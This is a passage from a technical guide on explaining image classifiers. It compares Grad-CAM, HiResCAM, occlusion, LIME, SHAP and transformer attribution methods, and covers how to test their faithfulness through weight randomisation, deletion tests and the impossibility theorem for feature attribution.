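Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings. It replaces the weight of each feature map with the average gradient of the score over the cells of that map, and then sets negative values to zero:

$$\mathrm{GradCAM}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \overline{W^k} A^k_i\Big), \qquad W^k_i = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_i}$$

In the example, every gradient is the weight divided by the number of cells, 0.75 for the first feature map and −0.25 for the second. Grad-CAM therefore gives 1.5 in the top left cell and zero everywhere else. Scaling the map for display removes the factor of ¼ between 6 and 1.5. More seriously, Grad-CAM's last step removes the two cells with evidence against the class. Another picture, whose class activation map has 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, has the same score of 1.5 and, after scaling, exactly the same Grad-CAM heatmap. The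 heatmaps match even though evidence against the class offset a third of the positive evidence in the first picture and none in the second. An auditor looking for doubtful predictions can see this difference by leaving out the last step and plotting the negative values in a second colour.

When the network's ending is more complicated, as in VGG-16, or when the user picks an earlier layer, averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight cells that don't affect the score. Suppose that a four-cell feature map has the value 1 in both top cells, but the score depends only on the top-left one, with a gradient of 4. HiResCAM multiplies values and gradients cell by cell, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k W^k_i A^k_i)$, and highlights only the left cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four cells, gets 1, and highlights both top cells. Cai shows that the two methods agree when the chosen layer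 is the one just before the final averaging, so an auditor can use either method at that layer of a ResNet.

Both methods are cheap, with one forward and one backward pass. Cai's Grad-CAM maps for the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet took 30 minutes with ResNet-50. Score-CAM, which avoids gradients by running the network once for every feature map, took more than 32 hours. (Eigen-CAM, another relative, ignores the class score and extracts the dominant pattern in the feature maps, so it cannot answer a question about a particular class.)

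This method is fast, but its map is coarse. A ResNet's last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The smooth blobs in published heatmaps come from enlarging that grid. They can separate a bird from its perch but are often too large to separate its bill from its eye.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods hide parts of the image and record how the classifier's score changes. They don't require access to the network's internals, so they also work on a classifier that an auditor can reach only through an online service.

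Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } i \text{ covered})$$

Samek and colleagues moved a 32 × 32 pixel patch across each image in steps of 16 pixels, which required 169 forward passes, one per position. They computed 2.4 maps per second for VGG-16. The maps are coarse but easy to read. As a rough measure of how much a viewer has to take in, the team compared the maps' file sizes, which averaged about 700 bytes for occlusion and 5,800 for integrated gradients.

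The grey patch used in occlusion may cause part of the drop in the score simply because it is unfamiliar to the classifier. Some researchers instead fill the covered area with a plausible extension of its surroundings, but then the result depends on the program that fills it. Occlusion also fails when either of two features is enough on its own. If a classifier needs only one of a cat's ears, covering one ear at a time leaves the score unchanged, and the map marks neither ear as important.

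LIME hides several parts at once. It divides the picture into segments of similar colour and creates many copies in which a random selection of segments is missing. Then it fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from which segments are present:

$$f(\text{copy}) \approx v_0 + \sum_i v_i z_i, \qquad z_i = 1 \text{ if segment } i \text{ is present, otherwise } 0$$

The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the coefficients $v_i$ form the map. Each copy requires a forward pass. The result depends on the segmentation, on how the program hides a segment and on which copies it draws, so a second run can give a different map. A segment that contains both the bill and some sky gets a single number, so the user cannot tell which of the two mattered.

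SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the segments or pixels, $d$ in number, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the score when only the set $S$ is present. Each player receives its average contribution over all possible orders of arrival:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the earlier example of the cat whose ears can replace each other, suppose that seeing at least one ear adds 1 to the score. Each ear is added first in half of the orders and is credited with the whole increase in those, so each receives ½, whereas occlusion gave both zero.

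Computing Shapley values exactly requires the score for every subset, which is infeasible beyond about 20 players. With 50 segments there are about $10^{15}$ subsets. KernelSHAP approximates the values by fitting the same kind of linear model as LIME to a sample of subsets. It weights the subsets so that a fit to all of them would give the exact Shapley values. GradientSHAP instead averages the gradients along paths from many baselines.

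The difficulty is again in defining what it means for a segment to be absent. One approach replaces the missing segments with fixed or randomly drawn content, whether or not the result looks natural. The other replaces them with content that is likely given the visible parts. If only a mallard's body is visible, the second approach would fill in a mallard's head, and the body would get credit for the head's effect on the network's output. Sarpong and Commey regard the first approach as natural for debugging, though they report that researchers disagree about which is better in general. Their view seems right for an auditor, who wants to know whether the network uses the background, not whether the background predicts something else that the network uses.

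Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed thirteen methods on eight networks. Occlusion averaged 11 seconds per image, LIME 1.5 seconds, integrated gradients 0.48 seconds and Grad-CAM 0.027 seconds. Small differences between these timings are not very informative, since SmoothGrad was recorded as faster than the plain gradient (0.021 seconds against 0.032) even though it has to compute several gradients.

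### Which class to ask about

Except for a few, such as Eigen-CAM, these methods explain a number that the user picks, usually the score of one class. Cai uses the predicted class, partly because the true class is often unknown in practice. In his example, ResNet-18 classified a photograph of a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" highlighted the shark's tail, whereas the maps for one correctly classified photograph of each species covered the whole body. Cai suggests that users would rightly be sceptical of such a prediction and might infer that the tail resembles a hammerhead's.

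The first half of that suggestion is reasonable, at least for someone who knows what the usual maps look like. The second half goes beyond the evidence, because the resemblance is a guess about what the network found at the tail. As with the reddish skin around lesions, the map shows only where the cue is. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes this as a basic shortcoming of attribution methods. Two correct predictions are also too few to show how often ResNet-18 recognises a real hammerhead by its tail.

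*T-TAME* (2024) includes a similar example of a map that can appear to explain a mistake. VGG-16 misclassified a lighthouse as a sundial, and the map for "sundial" was concentrated on the roof, which might resemble one. But the map for a vision transformer that classified the image correctly also emphasised the roof, along with other parts such as the fence, so a highlighted roof doesn't distinguish the wrong prediction from the right one.

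The map for the true class shows whether the network found any evidence for the right answer. In *TAME* (2023), the "flamingo" map for a picture of a bird gave no weight to the bill, while the "spoonbill" map for the same picture gave it a lot. This requires a trustworthy label, though. In *T-TAME*, three networks classified a picture labelled "dingo" as a timber wolf, and on inspection the animal evidently was one. An auditor who trusted the label would have looked for the cause of an error that none of the networks had made.

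*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) notes that separate maps for two classes may not explain why the classifier chose one over the other. Its method searches for regions whose removal changes the prediction to a chosen class. In a larger experiment on misclassified images, it found regions that changed the prediction to the correct class in 86% of cases. An attribution method can address the same question by explaining the difference between the two classes' scores. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) does this with Grad-CAM, framing the question as "Why P, rather than Q?"

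The small network from above makes the advantage clear. Call its class P, and add a class Q with weights 3 and −2 and the same bias. The score of Q is 1.0, so the network predicts P. The two class activation maps and their difference are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left cell is the only bright one in the Grad-CAM maps of both classes, yet it contributes nothing to the choice between them. The bottom cells decide that choice, because they lower the scores of both classes but lower Q's more. This is probably common when the classes are similar, such as two kinds of shark or two kinds of bird, because most of the features the network detects support both.

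Samek and colleagues explained a classifier's output for a picture containing both a car and a locomotive. When they explained the score for "passenger car", both vehicles contributed positively. When they explained the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the class and the combined probability of all the others, the locomotive's contribution turned negative, because it makes "locomotive" more likely and "passenger car" less so.

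One might expect the probability itself to serve just as well. Cai shows that, before the ReLU, a Grad-CAM map $E$ of the probability $p_c$ is a weighted sum of differences between maps of scores:

$$E^{\text{prob}}_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,\big(E^{\text{score}}_c - E^{\text{score}}_k\big)$$

This removes regions that support competing classes, but the whole map fades when the network is very confident, because all the $p_k$ are then close to zero. ResNet-18 gave one picture a probability of more than $1 - 10^{-15}$ of showing an axolotl, and the map of the probability failed to highlight the animal. This is a problem because auditors most want to find confident mistakes. The log-odds avoid it by dividing the competitors' weights by $1 - p_c$, which makes them sum to one.

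When the true class is unknown, a sensible routine is to compute one map for the predicted class's score and another for the difference between that score and the runner-up's. If a trustworthy label is available, a map of the difference between the predicted and true classes' scores is usually the most informative.

### What changes for vision transformers

A vision transformer, the design of the CLIP models that Hufe and colleagues studied, has no convolutional feature maps. It turns each patch of the picture (there may be 196 of them, with 16 × 16 pixels each) into a list of numbers called a token. The standard version builds up its summary of the picture in one more token, the class token. In every layer, attention mixes information between the tokens. In simplified form, the class token receives

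$$z = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the information from patch $i$ and $a_i$ is the fraction of attention that falls on it. The fractions sum to one, and they are largest for patches whose list $k_i$ best matches the class token's list $q$ (here $d$ is the length of these lists). After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the class token alone.

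Methods that need only scores or gradients, such as occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients, still work. Grad-CAM is harder to apply because the score is no longer a weighted average over a grid of cells, so the identity between the class activation map and the score doesn't hold. The final patch tokens also have no influence on the score, so their gradient is zero and a map of that layer would be blank. Nishankar and colleagues follow the common practice of using the input of the last block instead, dropping the class token and arranging the patch tokens in a grid. Results depend on such details. When the team measured how much Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, changed after small disturbances of the picture, they got 1.94 with their main software and 0.27 with a second implementation.

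Grad-CAM++, a popular refinement of Grad-CAM, can fail because it weights each cell by a fraction whose denominator can come close to zero when attention connects all the patches. It gave a blank or otherwise constant map for 12 of 100 pictures on ViT-B/16 and for 78 of 100 on another transformer, MaxViT-S.

Swin and several other transformers avoid these problems because they end in an ordinary 7 × 7 grid without a class token, so Grad-CAM applies to them much as it does to a convolutional network. But a grid does not guarantee that the map will concentrate on the object. On the larger of two EfficientViT models, which use a kind of attention that needs less computation, only 27% of Grad-CAM's weight fell on the object, compared with 58% for ResNet-50 and 18% for a random map. Nishankar and colleagues consider this a failure of the map and explain that the attention spreads information over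 the whole grid. This is plausible, but the low figure could also mean that the network uses more of the background.

It is tempting to use the attention fractions themselves as a map. Attention rollout combines them over all layers, starting from $R_0 = I$, with

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}$$

where $A_l$ contains the attention fractions in layer $l$, averaged over the attention heads, and $I$ stands for the part of each token that the layer passes on unchanged. This takes only a forward pass. But the formula contains no class score, so the map for "hammerhead" is identical to the map for "tiger shark". It also ignores the $v_i$, and a patch can receive a lot of attention while adding nothing that affects the decision.

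AttnLRP, published in 2024, extends LRP to attention. As Nishankar and colleagues describe it, the method divides the relevance of each product $a_i v_i$ equally between the attention fraction and the information from the patch. It then passes the fractions' share back through the softmax by treating that function as linear near its current value. If $s_i$ is the matching score that enters the softmax for patch $i$ and $R_{a_i}$ is the relevance of the resulting fraction, their rule simplifies to

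$$R_{s_i} = s_i\,\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

The bracket is zero if a patch's shares of the relevance and the attention are equal. If a patch has 20% of the attention but 50% of the relevance, its matching score $s_i$, if positive, receives credit for directing attention there. Unlike rollout, this method starts from a class score, so it can distinguish between classes. It needs one forward and one backward pass and took 57 milliseconds per picture. But the published rules cover only standard attention, and Nishankar and colleagues could apply them to only one of their seven transformers.

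### Choosing a method and reporting the settings

| Question | Suitable method | Passes per map | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which small changes would move the score? | Gradient, SmoothGrad | One forward and one backward, or $N$ of each | Noise; features with a saturated effect vanish |
| What separates this picture from a chosen reference? | Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Pixels that match the baseline get zero |
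| How does the score divide among fine details? | LRP; AttnLRP for standard transformers | One of each | The map depends on the rule for each layer |
| Which broad region supports the class? | CAM or HiResCAM, with negative values kept | One forward, plus one backward for HiResCAM | Coarse grid; hard to apply to standard transformers |
| What happens if one region disappears? | Occlusion | One forward per position | Reaction to the cover; features that can replace each other |
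| Which segments matter if only the scores are accessible? | LIME, KernelSHAP | One forward per altered copy, often hundreds or more | Segmentation, random sampling, meaning of absence |
| Why this class and not another? | LRP, CAM or integrated gradients on the difference between two scores | As for the method itself | Discarding negative values hides half the answer |

A class activation map that keeps its negative values suits a first look at a convolutional network because few methods take less computation. An auditor who suspects that the model relies on a small cue, such as a mark a few pixels wide, needs LRP or integrated gradients.

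Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution means something only relative to the assumptions behind it, and that researchers should publish those assumptions with the map. Another person can interpret and reproduce a map only with the following information:

- the network, its weights, and how the software resized and normalised the picture;
- the class, and whether the map explains its score, its probability, its log-odds or a difference between two classes;
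- the baseline, or whatever replaced the hidden parts, in actual colours;
- for integrated gradients, the path and the number of steps;
- for SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, the number of samples, the random seed, and the noise level or the segmentation;
- for occlusion, the size of the patch and the distance between positions;
- for LRP, the rule and its constants for each layer;
- for CAM methods, the layer, and whether the software discarded negative values;
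- the name and version of the software;
- every step between the raw numbers and the colours.

Authors often omit the last item, although it can change what a viewer concludes. For example, Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every number and then stretch each map to run from 0 to 1. This is defensible for comparing methods with different scales. But in the example with 6, 0, −1 and −1, taking absolute values makes the two cells that count against the class look like weak evidence for it. Stretching each map separately also gives its strongest cell full brightness, even when the network found hardly any evidence.

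## Testing whether a map reflects the model

Nobody can tell by eye whether a map is faithful to the model, and different methods often disagree about the same prediction. An auditor therefore has to test a method on the network in question before relying on it. Some tests take much more work than others, so it makes sense to begin with an easy one that can rule out a method altogether.

### Randomising the weights

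A map that reflects the model should change drastically if an auditor replaces the network's weights with random numbers and maps the same picture again. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tried this on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and on several smaller networks. They randomised the layers one after another, from the class scores down to the pixels, or randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged. After each step they compared the new map with the original, mainly by rank correlation.

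Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers of the network were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, stayed almost the same however many layers were random. An auditor cannot use such maps to find a fault in a network, because the maps would look much the same without the fault.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the team had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the absolute values of the maps remained correlated. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The two correlations can differ because absolute values ignore changes of sign. If randomisation changes four pixels from 6, −4, 2 and −1 to −6, 4, 2 and −1, their absolute values stay the same, although the two strongest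 pixels have changed sign. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the network does.

Whether integrated gradients passes therefore depends on the scoring. Two of the method's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly, pointed out in the same year that it passes if the score keeps the signs (recounted in Binder, Weber and colleagues, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, 2022). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that the rank correlation for integrated gradients drops to nearly zero once the last layer is random, and that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified react to randomisation. It makes sense for an auditor to score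 the version of the map that people will look at, because someone who plots absolute values will see the bird in either case.

Binder and colleagues also argue that the test cannot rank methods. Adebayo and colleagues had scored some maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = m(A,B)\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

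Here $m$ compares the average values of the two patches, the fraction compares their patterns using their covariance and variances, and $c$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the fraction is very small and the maps count as very different. Noise therefore gets one of the best possible scores even though it contains no information about the network. This favours the plain gradient, whose maps resemble noise in deep networks.

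Randomising a network's upper layers leaves part of its behaviour intact, so a faithful map should still partly resemble the original. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers' weights. In a ResNet, "skip connections" copy values past each block of layers, so much of the signal bypasses the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, and the LRP maps hardly changed.

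Even random weights tend to preserve which parts of the picture dominate. Suppose a unit receives inputs from two groups of equal size, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of giving the group of small values the larger positive contribution.

Several members of this team helped invent LRP, which scores poorly on the randomisation test, so they have a stake in the debate. But anyone can use the formula to check their argument about noise. Their other arguments explain why some similarity should remain while the lower layers are intact, but not why a map should stay the same when every layer is random.

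The test is therefore best treated as pass or fail. A pass shows only that the map changed when the weights did, and a map of fresh random noise would change too. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition. It recommends using several random draws, in case two maps are similar by chance.

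### Deleting and inserting pixels

The next test is whether the highlighted regions matter to the trained network. In the deletion test, the auditor removes parts of the picture in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. Suppose that two methods explain the same prediction and the auditor removes a quarter of the picture at a time:

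| Part removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, order from map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability, order from map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve. With map A, the probability averages 0.7 as the first quarter of the picture is removed, then 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15 over the next three quarters, so the area is the mean of these, 0.375. For map B it is 0.575. A lower area is better, so map A ranks the parts that matter earlier. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the parts in the same order, so a higher area is better. Both tests need a random order for comparison, since removing any quarter of a picture is likely to lower the probability somewhat.

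If a map clearly beats the random order, its top-ranked regions affect the output more than others. The test uses only the order of the regions, so the values 9, 3, 2 and 1 give the same curve as 4, 3, 2 and 1. It also doesn't show which property of a region the network uses.

A more serious difficulty, as with occlusion, is that the network may react to the blank patches themselves, which it never saw in training. If a black square covers a bird's head, the score may fall because the bill is gone or because the square's sharp edges resemble something else. Blanking out the highlighted pixels leaves one large hole if the map has a single large blob, but hundreds of small holes if its bright pixels are scattered, which can disturb texture all over the picture. A method could therefore win because its holes confuse the network more.

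ROAR ("remove and retrain") gets around this by training new networks. In the procedure described by *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training pictures, train a new classifier on the result, and look for a large drop in performance. Because the new network is trained on pictures with missing pixels, such pictures are no longer unlike its training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that Hooker and colleagues, who devised the test, found that several methods did about as well as a random ranking.

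However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the auditor wants to understand. If the original network recognises a species by its bill, a faithful map ranks the bill highest. But the new network, which never sees the bill, may learn to use the wing bar instead and do just as well, so the faithful map fails the test. The new network might also recognise a bird by the outline of what is missing. Testing ten methods with five sizes of hole also requires fifty rounds of training.

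ROAD keeps the original network and replaces the removed pixels with values that keep the picture closer to the training data than black patches would, such as estimates based on the neighbouring pixels. This takes much less computation than retraining. But the smooth patches it produces can still look unlike the training data, and if the estimates are too accurate, they restore some of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove.

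Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied measures of reliability from psychological testing to scores of this kind. They found that the scores can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, and that rankings of methods based on them can be untrustworthy.

### A breast MRI study of the choice of filling

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the filling matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. Of the 1,022 scans, they kept 116 for testing. They then ran the deletion test in steps of 5% with four ways of removing a patch. They replaced it with an extreme black, an extreme white or the darkest value in the same image, or they prevented the transformer's attention from using it. The extreme black and white were both outside the range of the test images.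 The table shows the area under the deletion curve for four of the orders they compared (lower is better). Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to take the class into account.

| Order of removal | Extreme black | Extreme white | Darkest value in the image | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
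| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

In the team's figures, the lead of the two best methods over a random order depends on how patches are removed. This is a narrower finding than the team's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the way of removing patches. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout have the two lowest areas in every column. They swap places, but this means little because their confidence intervals overlap. Both reduce the area by a third compared with the random order when attention is blocked. They have practically no lead with black patches, so an auditor who had used only black patches would have concluded that no method was any good.

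This is probably because a few extremely black patches disrupt the network's output so much that the choice of later patches hardly matters. All the areas in that column are close to one third, which is roughly what averaging over three classes would give if the output no longer depended on the image.

HiResCAM's result suggests that theory alone is not enough to choose a method. HiResCAM avoids an averaging step that can make Grad-CAM highlight irrelevant cells, yet with blocked attention it did clearly worse than Grad-CAM on this transformer.

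The study also found that much of Grad-CAM's success comes from being given the class to explain. Averaging its maps over all three classes raised the area with blocked attention from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.413 for plain attention rollout. Comparisons between Grad-CAM and plain rollout therefore partly reflect the fact that only Grad-CAM is given the class.

In the malignant case the team illustrates, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, so a doctor might have approved of them all despite their different scores. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Faithfulness can still be tested on such a network, but the methods could well rank differently on a more accurate one.

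### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The largest recent comparison is the one by Nishankar and colleagues, who computed maps of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with thirteen methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers. (Two of the methods worked on only one of the networks.) Their main measure of faithfulness was faithfulness correlation. It replaces a random set $S$ of pixels, many times over, and checks whether the sets with more attribution cause larger drops in the output:

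$$\mathrm{FC} = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}R_i,\; f(x)-f(x\text{ with } S\text{ replaced})\Big)$$

A perfect map would score close to 1. The average scores for all combinations of method and network were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test showed no evidence that any method was consistently better across the networks (p = 0.57).

These results do not show that all the maps are equally bad. The team used 20 sets of 224 pixels per picture. If attribution and drop were unrelated, correlations across 20 random pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the spread between pictures was 0.22 to 0.25, so a single picture's score is practically all noise. Each set also covers less than half a percent of the picture, which may be too little to affect the output much. The team also scored absolute values, which hide evidence against the class. Nishankar and colleagues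 restrict their conclusion to these settings. The settings are close to the defaults of a common software package, so many users would presumably get the same uninformative result.

Their other measure, which removes pixels 448 at a time, was somewhat more informative but inconsistent. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods were not quite significant after correcting for testing five measures (p = 0.055), and the team treats them as inconclusive.

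The methods differed much more clearly on localisation, which is the overlap between the map and the object. Even on this measure, their ranking on one network was a poor guide to their ranking on another. The average rank correlation was 0.35 between networks and only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. The popular version of this measure is also too easy. A map passes if its brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object, and Grad-CAM's maps passed for every picture on Swin-B. But the boxes cover 59% of the average picture, and only 51% of Grad-CAM's weight on Swin-B fell on the object itself.

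Localisation measures how plausible a map looks, so a faithful map of a network that relies on the background will score badly. For these reasons, an auditor can't take a ranking from the literature and has to repeat the deletion test on the network being audited, with at least two ways of filling in the deleted pixels.

### Pictures whose decisive parts are known

Nobody knows what the correct map for a photograph looks like. Computer-generated pictures reduce this problem because the experimenters decide what is in them and which parts determine the answer.

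CLEVR-XAI pairs scenes of simple solid objects with questions about them, such as what colour one of them is. A correct map should highlight the objects the question is about. FunnyBirds uses artificial birds that a program assembles from parts, such as a beak and wings. Experimenters can redraw a bird without its beak and measure how far the class score falls. Redrawing leaves no hole in the picture, and the new picture still resembles the training data if some of the training birds also lack parts. A faithful map should give the beak a large value if the score falls a lot and a small one if it doesn't.

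CLEVR-XAI assumes that the network uses the right object, whereas the bird benchmark redraws the bird to measure what the network depends on. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* recommends checking that a network has learned the intended reasoning, for example by reporting its accuracy. Redrawing the image is a better check, since accuracy is rather weak evidence when a network that relies on a shortcut can also be accurate.

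A method that passes can find known evidence in clean scenes with sharply separated parts, but it may fail on photographs, where fur, shadows and leaves blend together. The range of networks is also limited. According to the overview by Nishankar and colleagues, CLEVR-XAI covers only convolutional networks and localisation, and FunnyBirds adds faithfulness and a standard transformer but none of the newer designs. Researchers can apply the same principle to real photographs by planting a cue in them.

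### The impossibility theorem

All these tests concern particular networks and pictures. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what an attribution can guarantee in general. They consider an auditor who wants to know how the output changes when one feature varies within a certain range around its current value and everything else stays fixed. For example, the auditor may want to know whether the output reacts at all to the pixels of a watermark, and must choose between two answers using only the attribution.

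The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its output, or average output, for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole network. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

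One assumption is that the baseline has some weight outside the range the auditor asks about, which is normally true of a black picture or a sample of training pictures. The other is that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size.

One feature is enough to see why the argument works. Let its value be 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, and suppose that the auditor asks about changes of up to 0.2. Here are three possible networks, whose outputs run in straight lines between the values given:

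| Output when the feature is | 0 (baseline) | 0.8 | 1 (picture) | 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores small changes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network whose output rises | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Network whose output falls | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a single feature, completeness means the attribution must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. This is 1 in all three cases, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the output rises, falls or stays the same near the picture. Changing the output at 0 from 0 to 1 would make all three attributions 0 without affecting the behaviour near the picture, so an attribution of 0 does not prove that the network ignores the feature. For a picture with many pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues use networks whose output depends on one pixel in this way, and linearity gives that pixel the same attribution it would have alone.

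The formal result is that if a rule for reading the attributions has at least a 70% chance of flagging each network that relies on the feature, there is also a network that does not rely on the feature but that the rule has at least a 70% chance of flagging. Flagging networks at random 70% of the time would do equally well.

This result concerns the worst case, and training may be unlikely to produce such awkward networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in simple functions and in trained networks. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under mild conditions the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong for 25% to 50% of the functions. They also trained ten networks on each of three image collections (handwritten digits, clothes and small photographs) and used attributions to guess how the output reacts when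 a pixel changes by up to 10% of its range. SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as random guessing, although the last three sometimes did much better on tables of data with few features.

The image experiment tests small changes to single pixels, so it is weaker evidence against attribution methods than it seems. An auditor usually cares about the effect of removing a whole region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but it does not cover a range that includes the baseline. If the network adds up the regions' contributions separately, the attribution gives exactly the effect of setting a region to its baseline value. If the regions interact, the attribution can still mislead. In the example of the cat whose ears can replace each other, SHAP gives each ear ½, though removing one ear changes nothing.

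The theorem limits what a user can infer from methods that satisfy both of its requirements, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. It does not prove that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it. The theorem does not apply to methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient, which reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to a feature matters. However, these methods are not guaranteed to be reliable for other questions.

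What remains possible is to choose a precise question and put it to the network directly. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and that the auditor wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of width $\delta$. If there is such a change, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch of the range and not only at one point, so random trials will eventually hit it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ trials never raise a false alarm and detect the change with a probability of at least

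$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials give 92%. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching an estimated total of about 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels. Some methods need less computation, such as those that learn which areas to blur to change the prediction, but nobody has yet proved for which questions they are reliable. An auditor who only wants to know what happens when the watermark is removed has a much easier task, because testing that single change takes a few forward passes.

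## Projecting and grouping maps across many images

Even with a method that passes the deletion test, an auditor has to decide which maps to look at, and some shortcuts affect only part of a class. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag found on about one in five horse photographs. An auditor who looked at the maps of ten random horse photographs would have an 11% chance of seeing no tag and a 27% chance of seeing exactly one, which could be an oddity of that photograph. If the tag were on only 2% of the photographs, the chance of missing it in ten maps would be 82%.

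The simplest remedy is to average all the maps of a class. This worked for the horses because the average map had high values at the bottom left, where the tag usually was. But an average of 0.1 in a corner could mean 0.1 in every picture, or 0.5 in a fifth of the pictures and zero in the rest. Averaging also fails if the cue's position varies from picture to picture.

Researchers therefore use projection, which reduces many numbers per image to a few. Projecting the activations of one image condenses hundreds of feature maps into one or a few heatmaps, but it can't show whether a pattern recurs across images. For that, researchers project the maps of many images, which turns each image into a point and places images the network treats alike close together.

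### Reducing the activations of one image

Eigen-CAM starts from the same feature maps as a class activation map. Each cell of the grid has a list of numbers, one from each feature map, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combination of feature maps that captures as much of these numbers as possible. In the earlier notation, where $A^k_i$ is the value of feature map $k$ in cell $i$, the map is

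$$\mathrm{EigenCAM}_i = \sum_k v_k A^k_i, \qquad v \text{ maximises } \sum_i \Big(\sum_k v_k A^k_i\Big)^2 \text{ among lists of length 1}$$

A class activation map has the same form, but uses the class weights $w^c_k$ instead of $v_k$. Since $v$ depends only on the feature maps, Eigen-CAM produces the same map for every class.

In the small network from the section on computing maps, the first feature map has a 2 in the top left cell, and the second has a 1 in each of the two bottom cells. The squares add up to 4 for the first and 2 for the second, and the two don't overlap, so $v = (1, 0)$. The resulting map highlights only the top left cell, even though the bottom cells decided between classes P and Q. It would be the same if the top left cell counted against the predicted class.

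Eigen-CAM can be useful for locating the main object because mistakes in the final layers do not affect its map, but this also means the map cannot be used to detect those mistakes.

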